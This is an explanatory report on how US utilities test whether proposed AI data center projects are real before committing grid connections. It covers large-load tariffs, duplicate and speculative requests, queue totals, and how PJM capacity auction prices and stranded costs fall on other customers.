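# How US utilities test whether AI data center projects are real before connecting them to power

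## What are US utilities asking of data centers, and how does a connection work?

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones, which companies build to train and run AI, can draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, a company planning one has to ask the local electric utility for that power, usually years before the computers arrive. Utilities have received requests for far more data centers than are likely to be built, and many now want evidence and money before they commit to a connection. Amir (2026) reported the change in *How do you know what's real?*, published on the technology site TechRadar on 21 October 2026 under a headline about utilities making AI data centers "prove they exist" first. The headline also puts the share of planned buildouts that are delayed, stalled or canceled at 50%, without citing a source.

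Four weeks earlier, the trade press article *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) had already described measures to weed out speculative projects. It listed public backlash, shifting state policy and the way utilities earn their profits among the complications. A speculative request is a request for power for a project that is unlikely to be built because it lacks land, money or a customer. Journalists also call these projects phantom data centers. The connection process helps explain why utilities considered such requests.

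### Power, energy and the size of a request

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. A heater that draws 1 kilowatt (1,000 watts) for three hours uses 3 kilowatt-hours of energy. Grid planners work in megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts).

One gigawatt can power 750,000 US homes, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so a 100 MW data center needs as much power as 75,000 homes. Some new customers can exceed 1,000 MW each, according to *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* (Lindemann and Haynes, 2026). *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026), a September list from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, has more than 71 GW of publicly announced US projects,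 including factories. Those projects would need as much power as about 53 million homes, and the list covers only part of what the association's members have in their pipelines.

A utility has to size its lines and transformers for the most power a customer might draw at once, but much of an ordinary electricity bill depends on how much energy the customer uses. If a data center asks for 300 MW and then runs at a steady 60 MW, it uses 525,600 megawatt-hours over the 8,760 hours of a year. That is a fifth of what the equipment could have delivered, and the utility still has to pay for all of it.

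### Who is involved

The utility owns the local wires and, in many states, power plants too. Most Americans buy power from an investor-owned company, and the rest from a city-owned utility or a cooperative. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) explains that states grant for-profit utilities monopolies over delivery and therefore regulate what they charge. A state regulator, usually called a public utility commission or public service commission, approves tariffs, which are the published documents that set a utility's prices and terms. A large-load tariff applies only to large loads, meaning single customers whose demand is big enough to need their own grid study. Each utility sets its own threshold, often between 25 and 100 MW.

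Electricity also has to reach the utility over high-voltage transmission lines. In many regions, a separate grid operator runs these lines. PJM does so in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, and ERCOT does so in most of Texas. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities run the transmission grid themselves.

The company asking a utility for power is often a developer, which secures land and power for a data center and then looks for a tenant to lease it. Developers most want to lease to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and AI companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also build data centers for themselves. The company that signs the request may therefore not be the one that will use the power, and a developer may not have a tenant yet when it signs.

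### From inquiry to first power

A connection begins with an inquiry. The developer tells the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it wants and by what date. Within weeks, the utility gives a rough idea of whether the nearby grid has enough spare capacity. For a long time this step cost the developer little or nothing.

If the developer wants to go ahead, the utility studies how the new load would affect the grid. Its engineers add the load to a computer model and look at the hours of heaviest demand. They check whether any line or transformer would exceed its rating, whether voltage would sag, and whether the system would hold if it lost a major line or power plant. If they find a problem, they work out what the utility would have to build, at what cost and by when. In regions with a grid operator, the operator may also review the effect on the wider transmission system. This work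 commonly takes a few months to about a year.

A connection takes longer where many projects want the same part of the grid, because each study has to assume which other projects in the large-load queue, the list of large customers waiting for study and connection, will be built. If an existing line has room for 500 MW and two developers each ask for 400 MW, the second project needs a new line only if the first is built. If the first developer withdraws after the studies are finished, the engineers have to redo the second study, which delays the developer who was serious.

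Utilities increasingly charge for these studies in advance. According to Utility Dive's *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (2026), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, class upfront payment for studies as an "emerging" practice, their label for terms that appear in as many as two-thirds of recent large-load tariffs and are still spreading. In some cases the developer pays through a nonrefundable deposit.

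After the study, the utility and the customer negotiate contracts, which can take several more months. Some utilities sign them in stages because they need to order equipment before the final terms are settled. Dominion Energy's Virginia territory has the country's densest cluster of data centers, and Argus Media quotes the company's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, on two of these stages. A construction letter of authorization lets the utility start building. An electric service agreement is the full contract, under which the utility commits to serve the customer and the customer commits to pay. Ridge said that the letters and agreements Dominion had already signed more than covered its forecast of data center demand through 2045, without counting customers who had only requested service.

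Construction is usually the longest part. A data center of this size normally needs its own substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and a substation often takes two or three years from order to completion. A new high-voltage line can take five to ten years, mostly because of routes and permits. These are rough ranges, and a site beside a strong line with spare capacity can connect much sooner. But companies typically request power in about two years, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov.

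Osmonbekov also cites a Berkeley Lab figure showing that US power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years to get from their grid request to commercial operation. These projects are power plants, which wait in a separate queue, so the figure doesn't measure how long a data center waits. It matters to a data center only where the grid cannot serve it without a new plant.

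When the equipment is ready, the utility starts supplying power, though rarely the full amount. The contract sets a load ramp, a schedule for raising the customer's demand to the contracted level as the halls fill with computers. Pennsylvania's regulator proposed a default ramp of three to five years in a model tariff that Lindemann and Haynes summarize. With all the stages added together, a project that makes its first inquiry in December 2026 and needs a substation but no new transmission line might first receive power around 2030 or 2031, and full power some years later.

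Customers can get a flexible connection sooner if they agree to cut their grid use when the grid is under strain. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they cannot reliably serve. A data center may instead wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection and risk losing supply during periods of strain.

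### Why utilities used to take requests at face value

A US utility has a legal "duty to serve." In return for its monopoly, it must supply anyone in its territory who asks and will pay the approved price, and it may not favor one customer over another without a good reason. Long before electricity, courts put similar duties on innkeepers and ferrymen, whom travelers had no practical way to avoid. Utilities could still ask for a deposit, or for a contribution when a new line would cost more than the revenue the customer was likely to bring in. But a utility that turned a company away because its business plan looked weak risked a complaint to the regulator.

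It had little reason to want to turn anyone away, either. Regulated prices let a utility recover its costs and, on top of them, earn a return on the money it has invested in equipment. In simplified form:

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × investment not yet paid off)

If a utility spends $100 million on a substation and lines for a new customer, and the regulator allows a 7% return, the utility collects about $7 million in the first year for its lenders and shareholders. Over the following decades it also gets back the $100 million. It earns nothing if it never builds. Harvard ELI describes this formula as designed to make utilities expand so that supply would keep up with society's demand. The paper sharply criticizes how utilities treat data centers, but its description of the formula is standard. The formula also explains why the line under Amir's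 headline calls the AI boom what "should have been a golden age" for America's electric utilities.

Regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money that it spent carelessly, so building for a doubtful customer has always carried some risk. The question rarely came up during the long lull in US power demand. Gramlich dates the lull to roughly 2000 through 2023 and says the industry "got out of practice" at building. *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*, a commentary in POWER magazine, says utilities expected one or two large requests a year in that period, compared with 40 to 50 now, though these are round numbers and utilities differ a great deal. The big customers of the past were also easier to judge. Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs* (2025) says utilities long used special tariffs for aluminum smelters and paper mills. Data centers are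 larger than these customers and run closer to their maximum load around the clock, and their developers want power sooner.

### What has changed, and how widely

Developers now increasingly have to back their place in the queue with evidence and money. Depending on the utility, that can mean documents for the land, a study fee, collateral, a promise to pay for a minimum amount of power and a payment for leaving early. *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*, an explainer from the nonprofit Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA), describes the aim as more confidence that large customers will use electricity as planned, pay their share of the grid and commit for the long term. Utilities can write such terms into confidential contracts with individual customers. Publishing them in a tariff makes them the same for everyone. It also fits better with the duty to serve, because the utility must still accept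 any customer who meets the conditions the regulator has approved.

The shift is recent. In November 2025 utilities and grid operators were still telling Fortune (2025) that they had no standard practice for vetting these projects. Regulators had approved only 14 of the large-load tariffs in SEPA's database between 2018 and 2024, by Lindemann and Haynes' count, and then approved 29 in 2025 alone. SEPA runs the database with the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center, and its totals have kept climbing:

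| Date | Tariffs and service rules, approved and proposed | States |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | at least 65 | 34 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77 | 36 |
| 30 June 2026 | 104 | 37 |

Not all of these are in force. In March, regulators had approved 51 of the 77, and the other 26 were waiting for a decision. The 77 belonged to 60 of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities, though most of the 3,000 are small.

The research firm Halcyon had cataloged a much larger number, 264 filings, by 17 August 2026, according to Utility Dive. Its tracker covers data centers, advanced manufacturing and other large industrial customers. The two totals don't contradict each other, because the collections differ in scope. SEPA's *Database of Emerging Large Load Tariffs (DELTa)* is meant to cover all investor-owned utilities but only some city-owned utilities and cooperatives, so it probably misses some rules. It also includes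 tariffs for buying clean power, which do little to test whether a project is real. Its total of 104 is therefore a rough guide to how widespread screening rules are.

The minimum project size at which the rules apply also varies by utility. Among the 55 tariffs that Berkeley Lab and Brattle examined, it ranged from less than 1 MW to 150 MW, so a 40 MW project could face the full set of conditions from one utility and none from another. Some states no longer leave it to utilities to propose terms. According to Clean Energy Group (2026), Oklahoma passed a law in May 2026 that requires electricity suppliers to write separate tariffs for large customers such as data centers.

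## Why do developers request power for data centers that may never be built?

Because the rules vary this much, a request still costs little in many places. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a report from the federal Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes speculative requests as a rational response to scarce power, long waits, and the fact that most utilities did not penalize developers for withdrawing requests.

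### Why it pays to ask

A place in the queue used to cost very little compared with the project itself. ERCOT required a refundable study deposit of $14,000 for a project above 75 MW, according to Powell and colleagues. For a 500 MW data center, that was $28 per megawatt. Texas has since raised the charge.

Some developers request power to get information. They often cannot find out from public sources how much spare capacity a substation has, what an upgrade would cost, or how many rivals are already waiting. Many utilities treat such an inquiry as a formal application and assign engineers to it.

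Long waits also lead developers to file early. Powell and colleagues cite a veteran developer who, only a few years ago, could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. That developer now sells space two or three years before a building is finished, while grid upgrades and connection can take five to seven years or more. A developer who finds a tenant before applying will probably not have power in time for that tenant, so developers apply first and look for a tenant afterwards. Each precautionary request adds to the utility's study work and lengthens the wait, which gives the next developer more reason to file early.

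Most developers also have a choice of sites. A data center reaches its users over the internet and needs few workers once it is running, so it can go almost anywhere with reliable power and fast connections. Applying in several places and building where the power comes first protects the developer against a delay at any one of them. Suppose each site has a 40% chance of getting power by the date the developer needs it, and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* sites succeeds is then 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 40% for one application, 64% for two and 87% for four. Extra applications help less than this in practice because the chances are not independent. A shortage of transformers, for example, would delay all four sites. But each application costs only a refundable $14,000, so even a small benefit can justify it. RTO Insider quotes a report that calls the practice a "low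 barrier, low cost, low risk strategy."

Some requests also come from people trying to resell land. Buyers will pay more for a site with power already arranged because it saves them years. Andy Cvengros, a broker at the real estate firm JLL, told Quartz that farmers, other landowners and private equity firms were trying to get into the business of selling such sites. Some groups put land under contract, add a power study and try to sell the site for six times what it is worth. Each study produces a formal request to a utility.

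The sixfold markup is an asking price reported by one broker, who represents large technology companies in their property deals and so has some reason to call sellers greedy. It also applies to land with a study, which is much weaker assurance of power than a signed electric service agreement. Secured power plausibly raises the price of land when the alternative is a wait of five years or more, but the size of the increase is less clear.

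### Four kinds of request

These incentives produce four kinds of request, which can look much the same when they reach the utility.

A duplicate request can belong to a sound project. The developer has a tenant and money, applies at several sites or utilities, and will build at one of them. Charles River Associates (2026), the consultancy reviewing PJM's data center forecast, separates these "true duplicates" from "development optionality," where a developer is keeping its options open. The distinction matters because a company with requests at two sites might build at one now and at the other in 2031, and a planner who had removed one of the requests would then be short of power.

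Other developers intend to build but lack a tenant, a lender or both. Lacking one often makes it harder to get the other, because lenders want to see a tenant, tenants want to see power, and utilities increasingly want to see money. Some of these projects later find a tenant and go ahead.

Land speculators request power only to raise the price of a site and never plan to build on it themselves. A data center may still be built there if a hyperscaler buys the land.

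Finally, a developer with a real project, including land, money and a customer, may overstate how much power it needs or how soon it will open. A developer that expects to use 350 MW might ask for 500 MW so that it can expand later without a second study. Where the utility charges only for the power a customer uses, requesting the extra 150 MW or giving an optimistic opening date costs the developer almost nothing.

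A remedy for one kind of unneeded power request can miss another. A large deposit will deter most land speculators, but a hyperscaler can post several and keep its duplicate requests. Asking developers about other sites may expose duplicates, but it won't address an oversized request from a real project.

### How 500 MW of demand becomes 3,000 MW of requests

In a hypothetical case, a hyperscaler wants to lease a single 500 MW data center. Three developers compete for the lease, and each applies to two utilities because it doesn't know which can supply power first.

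3 developers × 2 utilities × 500 MW = 3,000 MW

The hyperscaler will use only one of the six 500 MW sites, so 2,500 MW of the 3,000 MW requested will not be needed. If all three developers applied to the same two utilities, each utility has 1,500 MW in its queue and might suspect that something is odd. If they applied to six different utilities, each utility has a single 500 MW request that looks ordinary. If the hyperscaler is equally likely to choose any of the sites, that request has a one in six chance of becoming a data center.

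Suppose every utility asks its applicants whether they have applied elsewhere, and all three developers answer honestly. The utilities can then cross out one request from each pair, cutting the total to 1,500 MW. That is still three times the real demand, because each developer reports only its own requests. To get to 500 MW, somebody would have to discover that all three developers are competing for the same tenant.

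The surplus requests may also remain after the competition ends. When the hyperscaler signs with one developer, the other two can withdraw or keep their places in the queue and look for another tenant. If they stay, the paperwork doesn't change, but requests that were duplicates now represent separate projects without financing.

### Why utilities cannot compare their queues

Utilities can't easily find duplicate requests by comparing lists, because developers keep their plans private. A landowner who learns that a hyperscaler is behind an offer will raise the price, and a rival that learns which substation has spare capacity can apply there too. *Fools Gold*, an August 2025 article by the environmental group Sierra Club, describes developers binding both utilities and local officials with non-disclosure agreements. Two neighboring utilities may therefore hold requests from the same company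 for the same project without being free to tell each other.

In September 2025, David Rosner chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power. That month, in *Chairman Rosner's Letter to the RTOs/ISOs on Large Load Forecasting*, he asked the grid operators how they avoid counting requests twice.

Some of the utilities served by the grid operator PJM said in a survey that they generally did not account for duplicate requests unless they knew that a customer had filed several with one utility, or with sister utilities under the same parent company. PJM described the survey in a reply enclosed with *Pre-Technical Conference Remarks of Jason Connell* (Connell, 2025). Only the customer knows about any other duplicates, and customers often refuse to disclose them for competitive reasons. PJM could not check for itself because it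 runs a queue for power plants but not for large loads, so it depends on what the utilities send. It added that outside forecasters run into the same confidentiality agreements.

Some utilities and grid operators have started asking customers directly about duplicate requests. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), describes a PJM change for 2026 that requires utilities to ask customers about duplicates and pass on the answers. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, asks customers whether they are considering other sites and uses the answer to estimate how likely a project is. Texas law requires large customers to disclose similar requests, but only those within the state, as Powell and colleagues note. A developer choosing between Texas and Ohio therefore doesn't have to disclose its Ohio request.

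PJM has also asked for more detail on individual customers. *Updated Large Load Adjustment Request Template* (Mooney, 2026) has spaces for each planned customer's name, site, contract status and deposits, and utilities had to return it by 4 September 2026. PJM can then look for matches among the names and addresses that utilities across its region submit. However, PJM may not learn much from a name if the applicant is a subsidiary that a larger company set up for a single site. Kahrl and Frick also found little, if any, information on how disclosure could improve the connection process. As the example shows, even if every developer answered honestly, there would still be three requests for one data center.

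### How much power do the queues add up to?

The United States has no official national queue for large loads, so the totals in the press come from adding up what utilities and grid operators disclose. The Sierra Club collected the figures that two dozen utilities had given in regulatory filings and investor presentations. A year later, Reuters combined the Texas queue with figures from ten large utilities' latest earnings calls, in a story that Allwork.Space also ran as *AI Infrastructure Boom Hits A New Bottleneck* (2026). A third total, from S&P Global (2026), is often cited with these two but measures something else.

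| Date | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over 700 GW | Data center projects that developers had raised with two dozen utilities, including early inquiries | Sierra Club |
| September 2026 | over 700 GW | 474 GW of requests from large users in Texas, plus about 270 GW of data center requests at ten utilities in the Midwest, mid-Atlantic and South | Allwork.Space |
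| June 2026 | 1,740 GW | Power plants and other generation projects waiting to connect, with no data centers | S&P Global |

The two 700 GW totals cover different utilities and different stages of a project, so their match is a coincidence and doesn't show that requests stayed flat for a year. The Sierra Club's count included 156 GW at Oncor, a Texas company that owns power lines, and Oncor's queue had passed 180 GW by May 2026, according to a July webinar by Kahrl and Frick.

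Some utilities report only projects with signed contracts, while others also count inquiries that carry no firm commitment, according to Reuters. In the same webinar, Kahrl and Frick put Georgia Power's large load at more than 15 GW in April 2026, all of it from customers that had committed to taking service. The gap between this figure and Oncor's therefore doesn't mean that Oncor will need to serve twelve times as much new demand as Georgia Power.

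The Reuters total is more than ten times what the industry estimates US data centers use today. It probably includes many duplicates, so there may be far fewer data centers than requests. It also leaves out most of the country's utilities, so the true number of open requests could be higher.

Power plant developers have also filed speculative requests to connect to the grid. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that wind, solar and battery developers also enter several queues at once, and that fewer than a quarter of queued projects have historically reached operation. This makes a high dropout rate among data centers plausible, but the rate can't be inferred from power plants, which face different costs, permits and buyers.

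### How common is each kind?

There is no good measurement of how many requests are duplicates. Levy (2025) asked Joe Bowring about the forecasts for *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*, an Associated Press story that Fortune carried. Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for PJM's markets, said "nobody really knows" what in them is speculative, double-counted or real.

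Most of the figures in circulation are ratios. Powell and colleagues cite an estimate from some analysts that there are up to ten times as many requests as data centers that developers will eventually build. RTO Insider reports a range of five to ten times from a former Google senior director. Neither source gives a count based on matching requests to actual data centers. These ratios also wouldn't isolate duplicate requests, because they include projects that ran out of money and sites that speculators failed to sell.

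The evidence on unfinanced projects is somewhat better. Developers have proposed more than 100 data centers in Pennsylvania, but a member of the governor's office told Reuters in 2026 that only 20 had applied for the permits they need. Most of the proposals had no power source or no customer. These figures are more useful than a multiple because they come from a state's knowledge of actual projects. However, they count projects rather than megawatts, and a proposal without a permit application may just be new.

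The Sierra Club cites data from 451 Research, a market research firm, on at least 50 US developers that want to build data centers above 50 MW but have few or none in operation. These developers account for nearly a third of the capacity in the firm's database. The Sierra Club calls them speculators, but the data doesn't show that, because a new company can have a rich backer and a signed tenant. Igal Feibush, who runs the developer Pennsylvania Data Center Partners, told Levy that he expects the vast majority of projects to fall through because many of their backers don't know what it takes to build a data center. His opinion is informed, but he competes with these backers.

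There is little evidence of land speculation beyond Cvengros's account. The broker told Quartz that utilities in individual markets were receiving requests for 30 to 100 GW, far more than they could supply, but did not say how much of that came from people selling land.

Overstated size and speed are easier to study in principle, because a utility can compare a finished data center's metered demand with its original request. But new areas have few finished data centers to compare. PJM told FERC that utilities there rely on what customers say they will use, and that it was unclear how dependable those statements are. In the reply that Connell enclosed, PJM gave this as its reason for applying its own guidelines on how fast a new load ramps up and how its demand compares with its capacity. Those guidelines don't measure how much customers overstate what they will use.

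Some utilities dispute that their own lists are heavily inflated. Vincent Sorgi, chief executive of PPL, told analysts in November 2025 that its data center projects "are real, they are coming fast and furious." PPL said that contracts backed the projects in its forecast, often with commitments of tens of millions of dollars. The forecast covers less than the 56 GW of interest that the Sierra Club attributes to the company, so it could be right even if much of that interest never leads to a data center. Demand from tenants is strong. Cvengros said that they had already leased 75% to 85% of the new data center capacity due through 2029.

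The best evidence of weak requests comes from utilities that started asking developers for money. Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and elsewhere, told investors in July 2026 that it had cut its tally of high-probability data center demand by about 40%, to 11 GW, after it tightened its collateral requirements. That implies an earlier tally of about 18 GW. AEP Ohio's pipeline fell by more than half after new rules there. Neither drop can be divided among the four kinds, because developers leave the list in the same way whether they have a better site in Indiana, have no money, or are serious but could not raise the collateral in time.

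## Who pays when a utility builds for a data center that never arrives?

If a developer withdraws a request before construction begins, the utility loses little more than its engineers' time. It loses much more if it has already built a substation for the project. In PJM's region, customers can pay for a doubtful project even if nothing has been built for it, because counting the project in the demand forecast can raise what they pay to keep power plants available.

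### From a request to other customers' bills

A large request for power can enter a utility's demand forecast years before the data center exists. If planners expect demand to exceed what the existing grid can carry, the utility proposes a new line, substation or power plant. The forecast is its main evidence that customers need the new equipment.

When the equipment is finished, the utility asks the state regulator to let it recover the cost through its prices. Regulators generally judge whether the decision to build was reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. A utility that relied on a careful forecast can pass this test even if the customer never arrives. Some states also require the equipment to be "used and useful," which gives the regulator grounds to refuse. If the regulator refuses, the utility's shareholders take the loss.

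If the regulator agrees, the utility adds the cost of building for the data center to its rates and expects the data center to pay a large part of it. If the data center never opens, or closes early, the utility still has to recover the cost, and at its next rate review it can ask the remaining customers to pay. The part the data center leaves unpaid is called a stranded cost.

In a hypothetical example, a utility with one million customers spends $500 million on equipment for one data center, and owning that equipment costs 12% of the investment each year.

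$500 million × 12% = $60 million a year

$60 million ÷ 1 million customers = $60 per customer a year

The 12% might consist of a 7% return for lenders and shareholders ($35 million), 2.5% to pay off the investment over 40 years ($12.5 million) and 2.5% for taxes and upkeep ($12.5 million). If the data center opens and pays the full $60 million each year, the other customers pay nothing for the equipment. If it never pays, each of them pays $60 in the first year and slightly less each year after, as the utility pays off the investment. If it pays in full for five years and then closes, $437.5 million of the $500 million still has to be paid off.

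In practice, the cost wouldn't be divided so evenly, because regulators split costs among households, shops and factories according to how they use the grid. The loss also depends on what the utility built, since a new main transmission line may soon serve a growing suburb, while a substation beside an empty field has no other use. Contract terms such as minimum demand charges and exit fees can move some of the loss back to the developer, if the developer can still pay.

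Grid operators often split the cost of large regional lines among several utilities, so customers can end up paying for a line that serves a data center in another state. Harvard's Belfer Center says this kind of cost sharing is breaking down because grids now need so much investment, and cites more than $30 billion of planned transmission upgrades in Texas.

### How a forecast raises prices in PJM

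PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. It buys these promises, known as capacity, in an auction that it normally holds three years ahead. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

The amount of capacity PJM tries to buy for a year depends on its forecast of that year's peak demand. For the twelve months from June 2028, PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) put peak demand at 165,954 MW and the capacity requirement at 156,013 MW of accredited capacity. The requirement is smaller than peak demand, even though it includes a reserve, because PJM counts each plant at less than its full output to allow for breakdowns. Each megawatt of forecast peak demand therefore adds about 0.94 MW to the requirement, so a 500 MW data center running at full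 power adds about 470 MW.

PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and then pays every accepted plant the same price. If a higher demand forecast raises that price, customers pay the higher price for all the capacity, not just the extra amount. PJM bought roughly 138,000 MW in July 2026, so each additional $10 per megawatt-day costs about $505 million over the year. PJM owes the plants this money whether or not the data centers in the forecast open.

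The price in that auction, the latest so far, reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day, PJM (2026) announced on 14 July. The price for the year that began in June 2024 was $28.92, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). At the July price, the capacity PJM bought costs $16.4 billion. A PJM simulation reported by POWER Magazine put the price without the cap at $554.72 and the total at about $29.7 billion. The auction still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its requirement.

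This effect comes from thousands of megawatts of combined demand, and no single project could have caused it. PJM had already accepted nearly all the capacity offered, so removing one 500 MW data center from the forecast would have left the price at the cap. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (Liu and Mays, 2026) reports that large loads, 97% of them data centers, had added more than 5,000 MW of demand in the previous auction.

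### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion in capacity auction costs to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total (46%) to data centers.

The monitor calculates such figures by removing data centers from the demand forecast, estimating what the auction would have cost, and comparing that with the actual total. Without data centers, the July charges would have been about $10.1 billion. The $6.3 billion difference is 38% of what PJM's auction actually cost, or a 62% increase over what it would have cost without them.

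These totals include data centers that already run as well as ones that PJM only expects, so they don't measure the cost of projects that never arrive. For the December 2025 auction, the monitor separated the two, attributing $6.5 billion to data centers and about $6.2 billion of that to ones that were forecast but not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Many of these will open, some of them late.

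Two changes that reduced supply also pushed prices up. Before the first big jump, in the auction of July 2024, PJM changed how it rates the reliability of power plants and excluded from the market some plants that it was paying to stay open, according to Synapse Energy Economics' *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025). When demand rises while supply falls, reversing either the rise or the fall would lower the price a lot, so the shares that analysts assign to each cause can add up to more than 100%. The monitor's figure is a sound estimate of what customers would have paid without data centers if everything else had stayed the same, but it doesn't show that data centers were the only cause.

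PJM says the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay. Some suppliers own power plants or have bought capacity at a fixed price under separate contracts, and the auction price doesn't affect what they pay for that capacity. The same caution applies to the monitor's $6.3 billion. PJM also says the price cap can't fix the underlying problem of demand growing faster than supply. Its priority, it says, is to bring new plants online and manage the growth of large loads.

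Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that PJM was acting "like it's business as usual." He wants data centers to contract for their own new power plants. For those that can't, PJM would hold a separate auction and buy capacity for them under 15-year contracts. Other customers would no longer pay for data centers that might not come. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases data centers cause, but Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

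Liu and Mays, two engineers at Cornell University, question part of the reasoning behind such proposals. When new demand raises the capacity price, money moves from customers without fixed-price contracts to the owners of existing plants, and the higher price signals to investors that a new plant would be worth building. In their view, the increase alone doesn't show that data centers have caused a cost they should repay, and shielding other customers is a choice about who should bear the burden. Even if the economics is right, households still have to pay the higher bills. The argument also depends on the higher price attracting new supply, and in July PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said, "The current system doesn't work to bring online new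 capacity."

Capacity is also only one part of the cost of wholesale power, which suppliers buy for their customers. Data centers accounted for 9% of all wholesale costs in PJM so far in 2026, according to monitor figures in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, August 2026). Total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion. Household bills also include local wires and other charges, so a 38% share of capacity charges does not mean that 38% of a household's bill goes to data centers. The increase is still large enough for customers to notice. *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* (Levy, 2025) reported a rise in Philadelphia bills, which PECO, the local utility, attributed to wholesale costs driven mainly by data center demand.

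The next auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026 and covers the year from June 2029. Its price must fall between $181.91 and $337.83, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026), a brief on the Compute Law Blog. Even the minimum is more than six times the price from 2024. On 27 November, the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction because the forecast includes data centers that may never be built. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor also supports a delay. PJM wants to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause (*Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, Focal News, 2026). FERC had not ruled by 7 December.

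PJM had planned a separate "backstop" purchase for the fall to cover its capacity shortage. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase, according to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026). *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM itself had said the plan would succeed only if states protected their retail customers from cost shifts.

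### What the utility stands to gain

Critics say utilities have less incentive to question large requests because they earn a return on what they build, while other customers carry much of the risk. In the $500 million example, the utility's lenders and shareholders receive $35 million in the first year, and other customers pay it if the data center never arrives.

Capital spending by 51 investor-owned utilities will total $1.4 trillion through 2030 if they carry out their current plans, according to a study by the consumer group PowerLines, reported in Development Docket's *Utilities Plan $1.4 Trillion in Grid Capex Through 2030* (2026). That total also includes replacing old equipment and repairing storm damage, so it isn't a measure of data center spending.

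Outsiders often can't check what a utility has agreed with a data center. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) gives the example of Alabama Power, which said its data center contracts would protect other customers but blacked out every key term and number in the copies it filed. The utility proposed giving regulators 45 days to examine each contract, which would then take effect unless they objected. Pomerantz is a longtime critic of the industry, but the complaint about secrecy is easy to verify from the filings.

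Utilities answer that the demand is real and that customers have backed it with money. PPL's Vincent Sorgi, who called his company's data center projects real, also told analysts that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist." PJM's shortage of power plants supports him, but his statement doesn't cover local equipment. A region that is short of power plants can still have a substation with no customer. A $50 million commitment, within the range PPL reports for its projects, would cover ten months of the yearly cost in the $500 million example, although much of the equipment utilities build for a single data center costs far less.

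Utilities also argue that data centers can lower everyone else's bills, and Pomerantz agrees that they can if regulators write the right rules. A data center that pays for its own equipment and contributes $10 million a year toward the existing grid would save each of the million customers in the example $10 a year. These savings depend on the data center arriving and staying.

Some companies are trying to protect customers from this risk by changing who owns the power plant. Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes a "GenCo" structure, in which a separate affiliate of the utility finances the plant and sells its power to the utility, which resells it to the data center. Because the affiliate finances the plant, ordinary customers shouldn't have to pay for it if the data center leaves. The parent company's shareholders still get a new source of growth.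 The utility would still recover the cost of any lines and substations it builds itself through its rates.

The profit motive explains why a utility might accept a weak forecast, but it doesn't prove that any particular forecast is inflated. Exelon's 40% cut shows that utilities sometimes lower their own forecasts.

### What happens if utilities build too little

A utility can also build less than its customers turn out to need. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, says there could be power outages if data centers connect faster than companies can build power plants. PJM expects reserves of 14.7% above peak demand in the year from June 2028. The figure for the year before was 14.4%, against a target of 20%, and PJM blamed the shortfall on a surge in data center load combined with supply chain problems. PJM says the shortage means it will operate with a smaller margin than its standard calls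 for, not that it will be unable to serve customers.

Some of this shortage may come from speculative projects in the demand forecast. Each megawatt of forecast demand adds 0.94 MW to the capacity requirement, so the 6,831 MW shortfall would disappear if about 7,300 MW of the forecast peak never materialized. In their model of the PJM market, Liu and Mays treat data centers that are never built as a buffer that frees capacity for everyone else. PJM can't rely on this buffer, though, because it doesn't know which projects will drop out.

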